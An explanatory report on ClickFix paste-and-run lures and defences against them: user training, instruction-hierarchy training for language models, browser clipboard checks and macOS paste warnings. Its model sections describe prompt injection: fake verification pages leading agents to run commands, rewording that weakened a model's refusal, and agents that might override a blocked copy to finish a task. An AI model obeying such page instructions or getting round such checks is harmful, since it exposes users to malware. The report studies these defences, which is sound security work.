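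The other cause is inattention. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu, 2022) distinguishes quick, habitual processing, which takes little effort, from slow, analytical processing. Deception usually succeeds when the victim stays in the quick mode. In the studies the paper reviews, vigilance and real expertise made people harder to fool, while heavy email loads and overwork seemed to make them easier to fool. Awareness of cyber threats alone did not appear to help.

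The rule about commands addresses the first cause very well. If genuine checks never ask the user to run a command, such a request is almost conclusive evidence of a lure, however rare lures are. The rule doesn't help a person who follows the steps without thinking.

Simulated emails can counter inattention by making deceptive emails more common. At San Diego, one simulation a month would more than double the number of deceptive emails an average employee receives, although that would still be only about one message in 400.

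A model doesn't get bored, and its developer can make attacks far more common in training than they are on the web. This creates the opposite danger, that the model will mistake harmless requests for attacks and refuse them. Much of the work on training models to refuse has gone into preventing this.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

The main method is to train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of its instructions by priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system that lets every program, including a stranger's, control the whole machine. Their hierarchy puts the developer's system message (the standing instructions for an application) first, the user's message second, and tool results, including web pages, last.

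The researchers then needed examples of lower-ranked text that agreed with the higher-ranked instructions and examples of text that conflicted with them. To create the first kind, they had a model write a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. They placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. This taught it to follow low-ranked instructions when they agree with higher-ranked ones.

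For conflicting instructions, they added a low-ranked instruction that contradicted a higher-ranked one and trained the model to answer as if the added instruction weren't there. If the model couldn't sensibly continue, the correct response was to refuse.

Wallace and colleagues treated web pages more strictly, assuming that any instruction on a page was a conflict. They trained a second model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it whenever it confused the original model. The model in training then learned to ignore the inserted instructions and give the same answer it would have given without them.

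They used these examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the correct responses. The second stage used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produced its own responses and earned more reward for those that people would prefer. Resistance to attack rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training. Training also worked far better than a system message that described the ranking.

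Training made the model refuse some legitimate requests. It followed harmless low-ranked instructions nearly as often as before on most tests, but less often on two sets of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected no noticeable loss in ordinary use. However, they trained the model only on text, and a computer-use agent may read a lure from a screenshot.

### How well models keep to the ranking

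A year later, many models still didn't follow even a simple ranking of instructions. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 tasks with contradictory formatting instructions. For instance, the system message asked for at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. The models obeyed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time, but when two conflicted, they followed the higher-ranked one in only 10% to 46% of responses, depending on the model. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

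The models could do better when Geng and colleagues labelled each instruction and named the one that took priority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, for example, rose from 20% to about 77%. The researchers also trained a small Llama model on four kinds of conflict between instructions and tested it on two others, with uneven results.

These failures show that putting instructions in separate, ranked messages is not enough to make a model follow the ranking. They don't translate directly into a failure rate for lures, because the tests set the system message against the user, who is a legitimate source of instructions, and the worst outcome was an essay of the wrong length. A model that gets sentence counts wrong might still refuse to run a stranger's command.

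OpenAI's later training set addresses this with much harder examples. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's updated ranking, which gives developers their own rank between system and user and puts tools last. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, a blank space for low-ranked text and a short program that marks the answer. The high-ranked instruction is deliberately easy to follow, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing in a certain format, so that wrong answers result from the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task.

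A second model, the attacker, writes a message to fill the blank. It tries the message on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on the score, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then gives several answers to the final message, the program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. As the model in training improves, the attacker has to find better messages.

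Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini, with these results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Attacks resisted in an internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Attacks resisted in CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, on tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
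| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score in the internal test came from a fixed set of attacks. The human attackers, 127 paid workers who could revise their messages after each failure, still beat the trained model on more than a tenth of the tasks. Only 0.4% of their individual attempts worked, so they had to be persistent. When the researchers trained an automated attacker against the finished model, its success rate also started low and climbed steadily. Tuning a lure page against an agent is more like these adaptive attacks than the fixed set.

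The training set includes harmless requests that look forbidden, and the program marks refusing them as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who reported only average resistance could present a much less useful model as an improvement.

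*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that published methods stopped at three or four levels of instruction priority and trains a model on five. It also treats some violations as worse than others, so a web page that overrides a safety rule would count as a more serious failure than a user who overrides a developer's choice of tone. This weighting suits lures because of the damage they can do.

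### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

OpenAI publishes the ranking it wants in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the order in an earlier version as platform, developer, user, guideline and then untrusted text. Web text therefore ranked below even OpenAI's default guidelines.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision keeps a chain of command for resolving conflicts and adds a section on how models should use context to judge what their users want. That context includes material from tools, according to KIberblick's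 *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

This emphasis on intent could help or hurt against a lure. A model that correctly infers its user's intent will infer that the user doesn't want to install malware to see a web page. But a model that tries to serve its user's purpose may also treat the false check as an obstacle to clear. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, offers some protection because it expects agents to carefully control real-world side effects while filling in details that the user left out. An unknown command can have almost any side effect, so an agent has good reason to stop before running one.

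In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A fake verification check in the middle of a legitimate task would make a good difficult example. The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick quotes the company's statement that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

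### When obeying the page seems to serve the user

Suppose a user asks an agent to download a price list from a supplier's site, and the site shows a fake verification check with instructions to run a command. The page presents the command as the way to finish the user's task, rather than instructing the agent to abandon that task.

The formal rule in *IH-Challenge* gives the wrong answer here. Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a process of elimination, in which the model starts with every possible response and goes down the ranks. At each rank, it keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy that rank's instructions. If none do, it ignores those instructions and moves on with the same set of responses.

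The user's request allows any course of action that might fetch the price list, including those that run the command first. The page's instruction is therefore compatible with the user's, so under the rule the agent should follow it. The rule protects against a page that contradicts the user, but this page presents its instruction as consistent with the request.

Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction on a web page. That is the right response to a paste-and-run lure, but the rule is crude. By their own definition, the model should follow an instruction that agrees with the user's request, such as a link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score when the user asked for that score. They trained it to ignore such text anyway and left a more refined approach for later. An agent that ignored all instructions on pages would struggle to fill in a form.

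A more practical approach is to let the model treat page text as information with no authority over it. The agent then presses a download button because it judges that this will get the file. But the statement that visitors must run a command to continue is also information, and if the model accepts it as true, running the command looks like the sensible next step. The ranking removes the page's authority but doesn't make the model doubt the page's text.

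So the model also needs to be trained on the lesson of the awareness campaigns, that genuine checks don't require anyone to run a command. Teaching this vaguely may not be enough, since Claude almost stopped refusing in Rehberger's demonstration after he changed some of the wording. A model that relies on recognising the page will fail when the page looks different. Training it to recognise the request itself would be safer, using examples of false checks, repairs and updates that have only the command to run in common.

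A developer can also make the hard case easy with a system message that forbids the agent to run any command it finds on a web page unless the user has asked it to follow that page's instructions. The page's instruction would then conflict with a higher-ranked one, so the hierarchy would rule it out. The evidence for hierarchy training is also strongest when such a rule exists, because every task in *IH-Challenge* contains an explicit high-ranked instruction. In a related test, Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, and their training reduced unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%.

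The rule depends on the model knowing where the command came from. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that correct labels are a security requirement, because a model gives more weight to any text that carries a privileged label. The rule also can't help when the user asks the agent to install a program from a page an attacker has altered.

| What the agent reads | Does ranking the sources settle it? | What else would help |
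|---|---|---|
| A page that tells it to email the user's files to a stranger | Yes, because this has no place in the user's task | Little else, if the training holds |
| A false check that demands a command | No, because the command seems to serve the task | Knowledge of what real checks require, or a developer's rule against commands from web pages |
| An altered installation page that the user asked it to follow | No, because the user has approved the page's instructions | Some way to tell that the page or command is not genuine |

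### How the two kinds of training compare

A correction to a model reaches every copy of it, though customers may stay on an older model for some time. Training reaches people much less evenly. At San Diego, employees saw the training page only after they clicked, on the assumption that people who had avoided one email didn't need help with the next. But 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months, and hundreds avoided seven emails and then fell for the eighth.

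People forget security training, which is why employers repeat it. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after a single month. A model doesn't forget through disuse, because its parameters stay the same until someone changes them. But its protection can weaken as attackers learn what works against it, much as the automated attacker did in *IH-Challenge*, so developers have to train it again on attacks the earlier training didn't cover.

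Neither people nor models can be relied on to recognise a familiar trick in new words. At San Diego, 8% of recipients clicked on one email about employee benefits and 31% clicked on another. Among models, Guo and colleagues' training carried over to attacks and tasks that it hadn't included, while Geng and colleagues' much smaller experiment had mixed success with new kinds of conflict. The difference may be due to the range of examples and to an attacker that kept adapting. None of these tests used a false verification check, so it is still unknown how well the training carries over to paste-and-run lures.

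Before an attack, it is much easier to find a model's failures than a person's. An employer gets one result per employee from each exercise, and Ho and colleagues stress that exercises need an untrained control group, because employees can seem to have improved when the email was just less convincing. A developer can test one model thousands of times and pay people to make it fail. In *IH-Challenge*, the reward for beating one version of the model on one type of task was usually $510, split among everyone who succeeded.

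After a real attack, people may be a better source of warning than agents. Someone who has pasted a strange command can have second thoughts and call the IT department, as the University of Florida asks people to do. An agent that treats the lure as a routine check may not mention it, and its user may see only the output they requested, such as a price list.

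## Checking what a web page puts on the clipboard

In most paste-and-run attacks, the command leaves the browser through the clipboard. This is the browser's last good chance to stop the attack, because the rest happens in other programs. In 2026 Opera and Google both began checking copied text for malicious commands.

### What a page needs before it can write

Browsers already limit when a page may write to the clipboard. *Clipboard API and events* (June 2026), a working draft from the web standards body World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets out the rules. The browser first checks whether the site has permission to write at any time. If not, it checks whether the user has just interacted with the page, for example by clicking. If so, the site needs only a weaker permission, which the browser may grant without asking the user. The page must also be in focus, so a background tab can't write.

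In practice, a web page needs only a click to write to the clipboard. By January 2024, Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, already let pages write plain text after any user gesture, according to *Web-Facing Change PSA* (Stade, 2024). Earlier, in August 2022, a participant in W3C's *Interoperability issue* pointed out that Safari and Firefox required a gesture but Chrome did not. Stade (2022) reported that by September of that year Chromium required either a gesture or an explicit permission. The permission exists for tools such as remote desktops, which have to copy text from another machine without waiting for a click.

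Clicking a false verification box meets the gesture requirement because the browser detects the click but not the user's reason for it. The browser then lets the page write to the clipboard for a short time, which is long enough for the lure's script to place the command there. The requirement stops a page from overwriting the clipboard without a user gesture, but it gives little protection when the user is tricked into clicking.

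Copying by hand isn't safe either, because a page can respond to the user's copy command by replacing the selected text with something else. The clipboard permission doesn't cover this method. W3C discusses it under "nuisance considerations" and leaves any restrictions to browser makers. W3C is much stricter about reading the clipboard, which could let a page steal a password.

Requiring permission for every clipboard write would probably not help much. Someone who believes a verification check is real would probably approve the request, and people would also have to approve one for every ordinary "copy" button. A contributor explained in Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox and Safari were resisting the write permission because there was no good way to offer it with informed consent. W3C's draft still contains the permission, alongside notes about its removal.

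### Opera's Paste Protect

Antipov (2026) reports in *Ctrl+C, Ctrl+V, Ctrl+стоп. Opera вмешалась в святое* that Opera released Paste Protect on 2 July 2026. It includes Hijack protection, an Opera feature since 2021, which warns users when another program replaces something they copied, such as a bank account number. It also adds Injection protection, which deals with malicious commands.

According to Opera (2026), the browser checks whatever a user or a website copies from within it. It compares the text with patterns common in malicious scripts and commands, using different patterns for Windows, macOS and Linux. Antipov mentions shell scripts, encoded fragments and commands for PowerShell, a Windows tool that administrators use to automate tasks. The check runs on the user's computer, and Opera says that it neither reads nor stores the clipboard's contents. The software has to read the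 text to check it, so Opera presumably means that the company never receives it.

If the text matches a pattern, Opera blocks the copy before the command reaches the clipboard. A popup explains what happened, a red warning icon appears in the address bar, and Opera recommends closing the tab in most cases. The user can view up to the first 120 characters of the blocked text. To copy it anyway, the user can hold down a button for more than five seconds or set Opera to always allow copying from that site.

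Blocking the copy can protect even people who ignore the popup. If they keep following the lure's instructions, they will paste whatever was already on the clipboard, which is probably harmless. The five-second delay should stop people from overriding the block by reflex, but a person who still trusts the page may wait and then override it.

Opera says that Paste Protect is on by default, but at launch this may have applied only to people who had chosen to receive new features early. In a companion post, Opera introduced it in the "Early Bird" mode of Opera One, its main desktop browser, and *Opera Browser gets new security feature to protect the Clipboard* (Brinkmann, 2026) described it as experimental.

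### Chrome's check on copied commands

Google announced its own check on 20 October 2026 as part of Enhanced Protection, the mode that also gained the new site warnings. According to Pogorelec, when a user copies a command that Chrome flags as suspicious, Chrome removes personally identifiable information from the copied text and sends the rest to Safe Browsing. If Safe Browsing finds the command dangerous, Chrome warns the user.

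Chrome checks the text the user copied, which may differ from the command shown on the page. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, notes that the displayed command can look harmless when the copied one is malicious. Even a careful person who reads the page before pasting may therefore miss the malicious command.

Chrome's check seems to warn without blocking, unlike Opera's. Neither Pogorelec nor Gangwar mentions Chrome stopping the copy or clearing the clipboard. If the command stays on the clipboard, the defence works only when the warning arrives before the user pastes and the user heeds it. Most people take several seconds to open the Run dialog and follow the remaining steps, so a server should usually have time to reply.

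Enhanced Protection is off unless the user turns it on. Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome* gives the default as Standard protection, which covers known dangers. In 2025, Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* reported that more than 1 billion people used the stricter mode, and Rijo found no newer figure in the October announcement. Chrome's check could therefore reach far more people than Opera's, but it misses everyone who has never opened the security settings, probably including many of those least able to recognise a lure. Gangwar reported that the feature was available on the day of the announcement, but Google gave no version number, rollout schedule or list of platforms.

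### The privacy dispute

Coverage of Chrome's check focused largely on the copied text that Google would receive. Gangwar called Chrome's scam protection "better — and more intrusive". Loupia (2026), in *Chrome détecte les arnaques ClickFix que des arnaqueurs vous font copier*, told French readers that they would have to send Google more data to get the protection. Miranda (2026) warned Spanish readers in the headline *Si usas Chrome, Google empezará a vigilar todo el texto que copias* that Google would start watching all the text they copied. In *Chrome の新機能と ClickFix*, the Japanese blogger Spiegel (2026) objected most strongly. Spiegel does not trust Google with any private data and so has not installed Chrome.

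Google replies that Chrome removes personally identifiable information before sending anything. In *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, Google also promises to use Safe Browsing data only for security.

Miranda's headline overstates what Google receives. Chrome presumably has to examine all copied text locally to find suspicious commands, but Google says the browser sends only those commands to the server. Ordinary text, such as a recipe or a personal letter, should stay on the user's computer.

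The objection is stronger for people who copy commands. W3C warns in its draft that the clipboard may hold names, addresses or passwords. Commands can also contain access keys, the names of a company's internal servers, or file paths that reveal a confidential project. These don't necessarily identify a person, and neither Gangwar nor Pogorelec explains whether Chrome's filter removes them. Google promises not to keep page text or train models on it, but neither writer mentions Google extending that promise to copied commands.

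Consent is also a problem, because a person who turned on Enhanced Protection in 2020 did so six years before it covered copied text. Its users had already accepted some loss of privacy, since it sent Google the addresses of visited sites and small samples of their content.

Opera's local check avoids most of these problems but lacks some advantages of a server. Google can change its analysis for everyone at once and hide the details from attackers, who can study a program that runs on their own computers. It can also use Safe Browsing's data on other attacks. Neither company has given a detection rate for its check, so it is unknown whether these advantages improve detection. A browser could combine the two approaches by blocking obvious cases locally and asking the user before sending a doubtful command to a server.

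### False alarms for people who copy commands

text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), a blog post written two years before either check appeared, explains why browser makers hesitated. Blocking copies or warning about every paste into a sensitive place would annoy people, because "99.99% of the time, nothing bad is happening". That is surely a guess, but if malicious pastes are anywhere near that rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones, as they can for lure pages.

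Opera and Chrome avoid most of these false alarms by reacting only to text that looks like a dangerous command. Most people rarely copy commands from web pages, so they should rarely see a mistaken warning. Developers and system administrators, who copy commands every day, will see most of the remaining false alarms.

Installation commands are the hardest to judge, because a genuine one often downloads a script and runs it, just as a lure's command does. The main difference is whether the script is malicious, and the command's wording may give a detector almost no evidence of that. The detector needs to know something about the site that supplied the command or the server the command contacts.

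Suppose a developer copies 20 commands a day and the check wrongly flags 5% of them. The developer then gets one false alarm a day. Overriding it in Opera takes only five seconds, but after a few months of daily false alarms, the developer will hold down the button without reading the popup, and will probably do the same when the alarm is real. A false alarm in Chrome takes less time because the copy seems to go through anyway, but it builds the same habit.

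Opera lets developers exempt sites they trust, and gives GitHub, where programmers share code, as an example. Opera doesn't check the content of commands copied from an exempted site and relies entirely on where they came from. This is reasonable for a company's own documentation. GitHub is riskier because millions of strangers publish there, and the exemption seems to cover the whole site. Exempting a single project would be safer, but Opera doesn't mention that option.

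text/plain considers a different use of origin. Windows already gives extra scrutiny to files from the internet, and the post asks whether something similar could work for the clipboard. With such a label, the program that receives a pasted command could tell that it came from a web page, however harmless it looked. The browser would only have to attach the label, leaving the decision to the terminal or the Run dialog, where a developer and an accountant could have different settings.

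### What testing exists

Antipov, Gangwar and Pogorelec describe what the two checks are meant to do but give no detection rates, false positive rates or other results from testing them against lures, so both count as untested.

By early December 2026, Opera's check had been out for five months and Chrome's for less than seven weeks. Even if infections had fallen in that time, it would be hard to credit the browsers, because criminals change their campaigns from month to month for other reasons. Any early success might also be temporary. Attackers have had little reason to adapt to Opera's patterns, but Chrome has far more users, which gives them more reason to adapt to its patterns.

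The closest thing to an adversarial test comes from the security company Eye Security, which built an earlier check of this kind. Its Chrome extension, *ClickFix Block*, intercepts a script's attempt to copy text, searches the text for suspicious keywords and displays a warning if it finds any. The company's staff attacked the extension almost as soon as they had built it and found ways around it. They did so again after strengthening it and releasing it internally.

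This was an informal exercise with a simple keyword filter, so it doesn't show that Opera's or Google's check is equally weak. But the result is what one would expect of a content check, and Opera concedes that no system can catch every attack. A useful independent test would use recent real lures, let the testers adapt them, and include a large set of genuine installation commands to measure false alarms. It would also count how many people ran the command after a warning.

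Like Chrome's inspection of pages, these checks run in the intended victim's browser, so they can still work when a site hides its lure from scanners. Microsoft (2026) describes such a campaign, reported in August, whose page examined each visitor's browser and showed the lure mainly to visitors who seemed to be using a real Mac.

### Company policies and managed browsers

An organisation can set rules for its employees' browsers. For example, an employer could presumably turn on Enhanced Protection for everyone, so that the defence would not depend on each person opting in.

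Push Security says that device settings and group policy (Windows' system for managing many computers at once) can block pages from writing to the clipboard, but that this doesn't stop ClickFix because the user's click starts the copy. This fits Stade's description of Chromium, which requires either a permission or a user gesture, so a page without the permission can still copy when the user clicks. Push Security sells browser security and has a commercial interest in finding the built-in controls inadequate. Testing each browser's current policies would settle the question.

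Some companies sell managed browsers, which give employers closer control. Palo Alto Networks' *Browser Threat Brief* describes a fake trading platform that showed the lure to its targets and harmless content to other visitors. The company says its Prisma Browser protects customers from this campaign, and argues for combining evidence from the page's behaviour, the clipboard, the user's actions and the web address. This is more promising than checking the command alone, because a command that downloads a script is normal on a software project's site but very suspicious on a page that has just shown a verification box. However, the company gives no measured detection rate to support its claim that the browser protects customers.

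A stricter policy would stop employees from copying anything that looks like a command unless it came from an approved site. It would catch malicious commands that resemble no known attack, as long as the browser could recognise them as commands. For accounting staff, who almost never need to copy a command, the list of approved sites could be empty. Developers would need a long list, which someone would have to maintain. An employer that uses a vendor's servers for this analysis also faces the same privacy question as Chrome's users, but it is deciding about its employees' copied text rather than its own.

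### When an agent does the copying

An agent can satisfy the gesture requirement as easily as a person, because when software controls the mouse, the browser receives what looks like an ordinary click. In Rehberger's demonstration, the agent clicked a button and the page's script filled the clipboard.

What happens next depends on which browser the agent is using and how it works. Opera's two posts address human users, and neither they nor Pogorelec's and Gangwar's accounts of Chrome mention agents. It's unclear whether the browsers that AI companies build for their agents include a comparable check. Using Chromium's code doesn't guarantee one, since Opera's browser is also based on Chromium and Opera had to add Paste Protect itself.

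The table shows what the published designs imply for an agent running in ordinary Opera or Chrome with the check turned on. All of it is inference, unsupported by any test.

| How the command reaches the terminal | Opera's check | Chrome's check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pastes what the page copied | Should block the copy if it recognises the command | Should produce a warning, but the agent may be able to paste anyway |
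| The agent reads the command and types it | Has no copy to inspect | Has no copy to inspect |
| The agent passes the command to a separate tool that runs it | Has no copy to inspect | Has no copy to inspect |

Opera's design probably transfers better because blocking doesn't depend on anyone noticing the popup. The agent would find the wrong text on the clipboard, or none. It might then give up, but it might also treat the failed copy as a technical problem and type the command from the page. Rehberger's agent typed its command in one version of the attack, so this is realistic. An agent that can click can also hold down Opera's override button, and it might do so to finish its task.

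How well Chrome's warning works depends largely on who sees it. An agent that works from screenshots of the whole desktop could read it and might stop, but one that receives only the page would probably miss it, just as it would miss a warning in the address bar. The user would see it only if they were watching. If the agent is working on a remote machine or in a background window, the warning may go unseen.

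An agent's developer could fix this by having the browser send the result of its check directly to the software that runs the agent. That software could withhold access to the terminal, tell the model why, and notify the user. It could also apply the same check to every command the agent is about to run, including those it types or passes to a tool. A browser can't do this for a person because it has no access to the command once the person switches to another program. The agent's software handles both the page and the command, so it doesn't need to rely on the clipboard.

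False alarms would then be a problem mainly for coding agents, which routinely run many commands and often take them from documentation. An agent that only shops or fills in forms has little reason to run commands, so its developer could block every command that came from a page with little disruption to its work.

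## Operating-system warnings when a command is pasted

After a page has copied its command to the clipboard, the next chance to stop the attack is when the person pastes it. A warning at that point must come from the operating system or the program receiving the text. Some of these warnings are much older than ClickFix. Apple introduced the most elaborate one in March 2026.

### Earlier warnings and what they assume

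Around 2011, according to text/plain, attackers were persuading people to paste a script into the browser's address bar. The script gave the attackers access to the person's Facebook account and spread the attack to their friends. Browser makers responded by making the address bar delete the prefix that identifies pasted text as a script, so anyone who wants to run one there has to type the prefix. The change protects people who don't suspect anything is wrong, and it inconveniences few others because hardly anyone has a good reason to paste a script into the address bar.

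The browser's developer console, a panel where programmers test code, was harder to protect because programmers paste into it all the time. Sites such as WordPress.com put their own warnings there, and later Chromium and Firefox began to block pasting until the user types a short phrase. The browser makers assume that programmers won't mind typing the phrase once, which seems safe, and that anyone else will stop and read the warning. The second assumption is less certain, because someone already following a list of instructions may take the phrase for one more step.

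Windows Terminal, Microsoft's main program for typing commands, has two paste warnings, both on by default according to Microsoft's *Interaction settings in Windows Terminal*. One appears when the pasted text has more than one line. In most terminals a line break runs the command before it, so text with several lines could start running before the user can check it. The other appears when the text is larger than 5 KiB, mainly to keep people from freezing the terminal by accidentally pasting a huge block.

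The multi-line warning gives users time to read the command, which helps only if they can understand it. The warning also relies on users having some idea that they might be under attack, as text/plain points out. A system administrator might well notice an extra command in the text, but an accountant learns from the dialog only that the text has several lines, and the lure page has already told them to expect something technical.

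Attackers evidently don't see the warnings as much of an obstacle. In February 2026, Microsoft saw a campaign that directed people to Windows Terminal instead of the Run dialog. SecurityWeek reports that the commands led to Lumma Stealer infections, but it doesn't report whether victims saw a warning and dismissed it.

### The two kinds of alert in macOS 26.4

Apple released macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, according to Howard Oakley in eclecticlight.co's *Last Week on My Mac*. Until then, Macs had little protection against pasted commands. Patrick Wardle's *ClickFix* (2026) explains that the existing defences didn't help because they check apps, not commands pasted into an open terminal. Gatekeeper checks downloaded apps before they open, and notarization is a scan that Apple runs on apps before developers distribute them.

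Lures also reached Mac users who were searching for help. In February 2026 Moonlock Lab, a security team at the software company MacPaw, found lures among Google's sponsored results for common questions about Macs. One was on a user-published page on Anthropic's chatbot service. More than 15,000 people had already seen the campaign. Oakley followed a similar result to instructions on ChatGPT's website. People may well trust instructions on these chatbot sites that they would distrust on an unknown site.

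Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two kinds of macOS alert. The first, headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked", appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal, the Mac's built-in terminal program, pastes a command from a website, chat agent, messaging app or email app. The person can cancel or paste anyway. The second appears when macOS finds known malware in a command or script. When macOS blocks a paste for this reason, Apple describes no way to continue, only how to report a website that it has wrongly listed as deceptive.

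In the more technical *Terminal and script protections*, Apple says that the first alert appears "regardless of the contents" of the paste. It depends on three conditions:

- the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days
- the Mac has no common developer tools installed
- the text came from one of a set of apps, including popular browsers, Mail, Messages and common third-party messaging apps.

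Apple also leaves out the first 24 hours after someone sets up a Mac, when people often paste commands to configure it.

The malware block covers every terminal program, including those not made by Apple. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, monitors the programs that a pasted command starts. It checks the addresses they contact against a list of malicious sites and watches for behaviour typical of known malware. If it finds either, it blocks the program and notifies the user.

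The first alert therefore checks where the command came from, while the second checks the command's text and what it does.

### How macOS knows where the text came from

Within days of the release, Mac security researcher Ferdous Saljooki worked out how the first alert operates. Adam Codega summarises his findings in *macOS Tahoe 26.4*. When someone pastes into Terminal, the program checks which app put the text on the clipboard. It identifies the app by its code signature, a digital seal that is more reliable than the app's name. If the signature matches one of 74 listed apps and the other conditions hold, Terminal shows the alert, even if the text is only "hello world".

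Even before version 26.4, the researcher Koh Nakagawa had noticed a reference to an undocumented "paste event" in XProtect. In *No Paste for You!* (2026), Wardle describes running XProtect in a virtual machine, pausing it as he pasted some text, and examining the message it received. The message identified the source and target apps and included the full text. It was also a request for permission, so macOS holds the paste until XProtect allows or denies it. As a check, Wardle wrote a small program to receive the same messages, and it correctly reported a paste from Safari into Terminal.

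Saljooki and Wardle were probably looking at different parts of the system. Terminal's own lookup would be enough for the first alert, while the malware block needs XProtect. In both cases, macOS can identify the source and target of the paste before anything runs, and can refuse the paste on that basis alone. Scrambling the command defeats many content checks but does not change the source.

### Why the press reported that it flags certain commands

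MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* reported that macOS 26.4 warns people who paste "certain commands" that may be harmful. MacRumors did not yet know which commands triggered the warning, and said it didn't always appear.

The warning appeared inconsistently because it depends on the user's history, which a tester could easily overlook. Someone who tries five commands on a Mac where they often use Terminal will see no warning for any of them. Another person on a different Mac may see one for the first command they paste. Both could reasonably conclude that the command determines whether the warning appears.

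In *Saving us from ourselves?* (2026), the blogger Dr. Drang describes copying a command from Safari that downloaded and ran a file from his own server, deleting a test folder. macOS gave no warning, and he wondered whether there was any protection. He had been worried that Apple would interfere with how he normally works, so he very likely uses Terminal often enough to be exempt from the warning. The malware block didn't apply either, because his server wasn't a known source of malware.

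"Certain commands" fairly describes the malware block, which does depend on what the command does. Apple could have prevented the confusion by explaining the feature at launch, but *Apple reveals why macOS might block your Terminal prompt* (Christoffel, 2026) reported the support page as new on 15 June, almost three months after the release.

### Warning only the people most at risk

Apple's conditions can reduce false alarms. Suppose people make a million pastes into Terminal, of which 100 are malicious, and people who rarely use Terminal make only 10,000 of the pastes but 90 of the malicious ones. If Terminal warned on every paste, one warning in 10,000 would be correct. If it warned only the occasional users, about one in 111 would be correct, and the warnings would still cover 90 of the 100 attacks. These numbers are invented, but the real pattern is probably similar, and limiting the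 warning to text from browsers and messaging apps should further raise the share of warnings that are correct.

The alert also suits these users because they can recognise the situation it describes without understanding the command. It warns that scammers often encourage people to paste things into Terminal, through websites, chat agents or phone calls. But Apple also tells people to continue only if they are certain what the command does and where it came from. Most of these users can't judge what it does, and they may be wrongly certain where it came from because the lure page imitates a company they trust.

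The users Apple exempts from the warning have only the malware block to protect them. According to Codega, more than 30 developer programs, including the code editor VS Code, switch the warning off, so most technical users will never see it. Wardle half-jokingly hopes that experienced Terminal users won't fall for ClickFix, but SecurityWeek mentions a variant called InstallFix that relies on copies of AI tools' websites. People who install such tools often expect to paste a command, and many probably have developer software already. They may also have access keys and source code on their machines, which makes them attractive victims.

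Codega also reports a condition that isn't on Apple's list: the warning never appears again once a person has chosen to paste anyway. This avoids approval fatigue, but a person who pasted one genuine repair command from a printer company's help page would never see the warning again. Bringing it back after a few months would protect people much better and annoy them hardly more.

### BlockBlock and the private paste event

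In February 2026, about five weeks before Apple released its paste warning, Wardle added one to BlockBlock, a free Mac security tool from his nonprofit, the Objective-See Foundation. When someone uses the keyboard shortcut for pasting in one of several common terminals, BlockBlock freezes the terminal, shows the user the contents of the clipboard, and offers to allow or block the paste. Blocking it also empties the clipboard.

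BlockBlock ignores both the wording of the command and its source. Wardle considered limiting the alerts to text from browsers, but some lures arrive by chat or email. Apple solved the same problem by including messaging and email apps in its list. BlockBlock produces more false alarms, which Wardle accepts because he built the tool mainly for people who rarely use a terminal. After the user approves one paste, BlockBlock allows further pastes in the same Terminal session. Wardle acknowledges that it also misses pastes made without the shortcut.

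Wardle reports that BlockBlock has detected new malware, including Infiniti Stealer. This is an advantage over a list of known threats, but a tool that alerts on every paste will detect every attack that involves one. Wardle gives no figures on how often people then press the right button, which is the harder test.

| Warning | What triggers it | Does the text matter? | Can the user continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
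| Browser developer console | Pasting before the user has typed the phrase | No | Yes, after typing the phrase |
| Windows Terminal | Text with several lines, or a very large amount | Only its length and line breaks | Yes |
| BlockBlock | A keyboard paste into a common terminal | No | Yes |
| macOS, possible malware | A paste from a listed app by someone who rarely uses Terminal | No | Yes |
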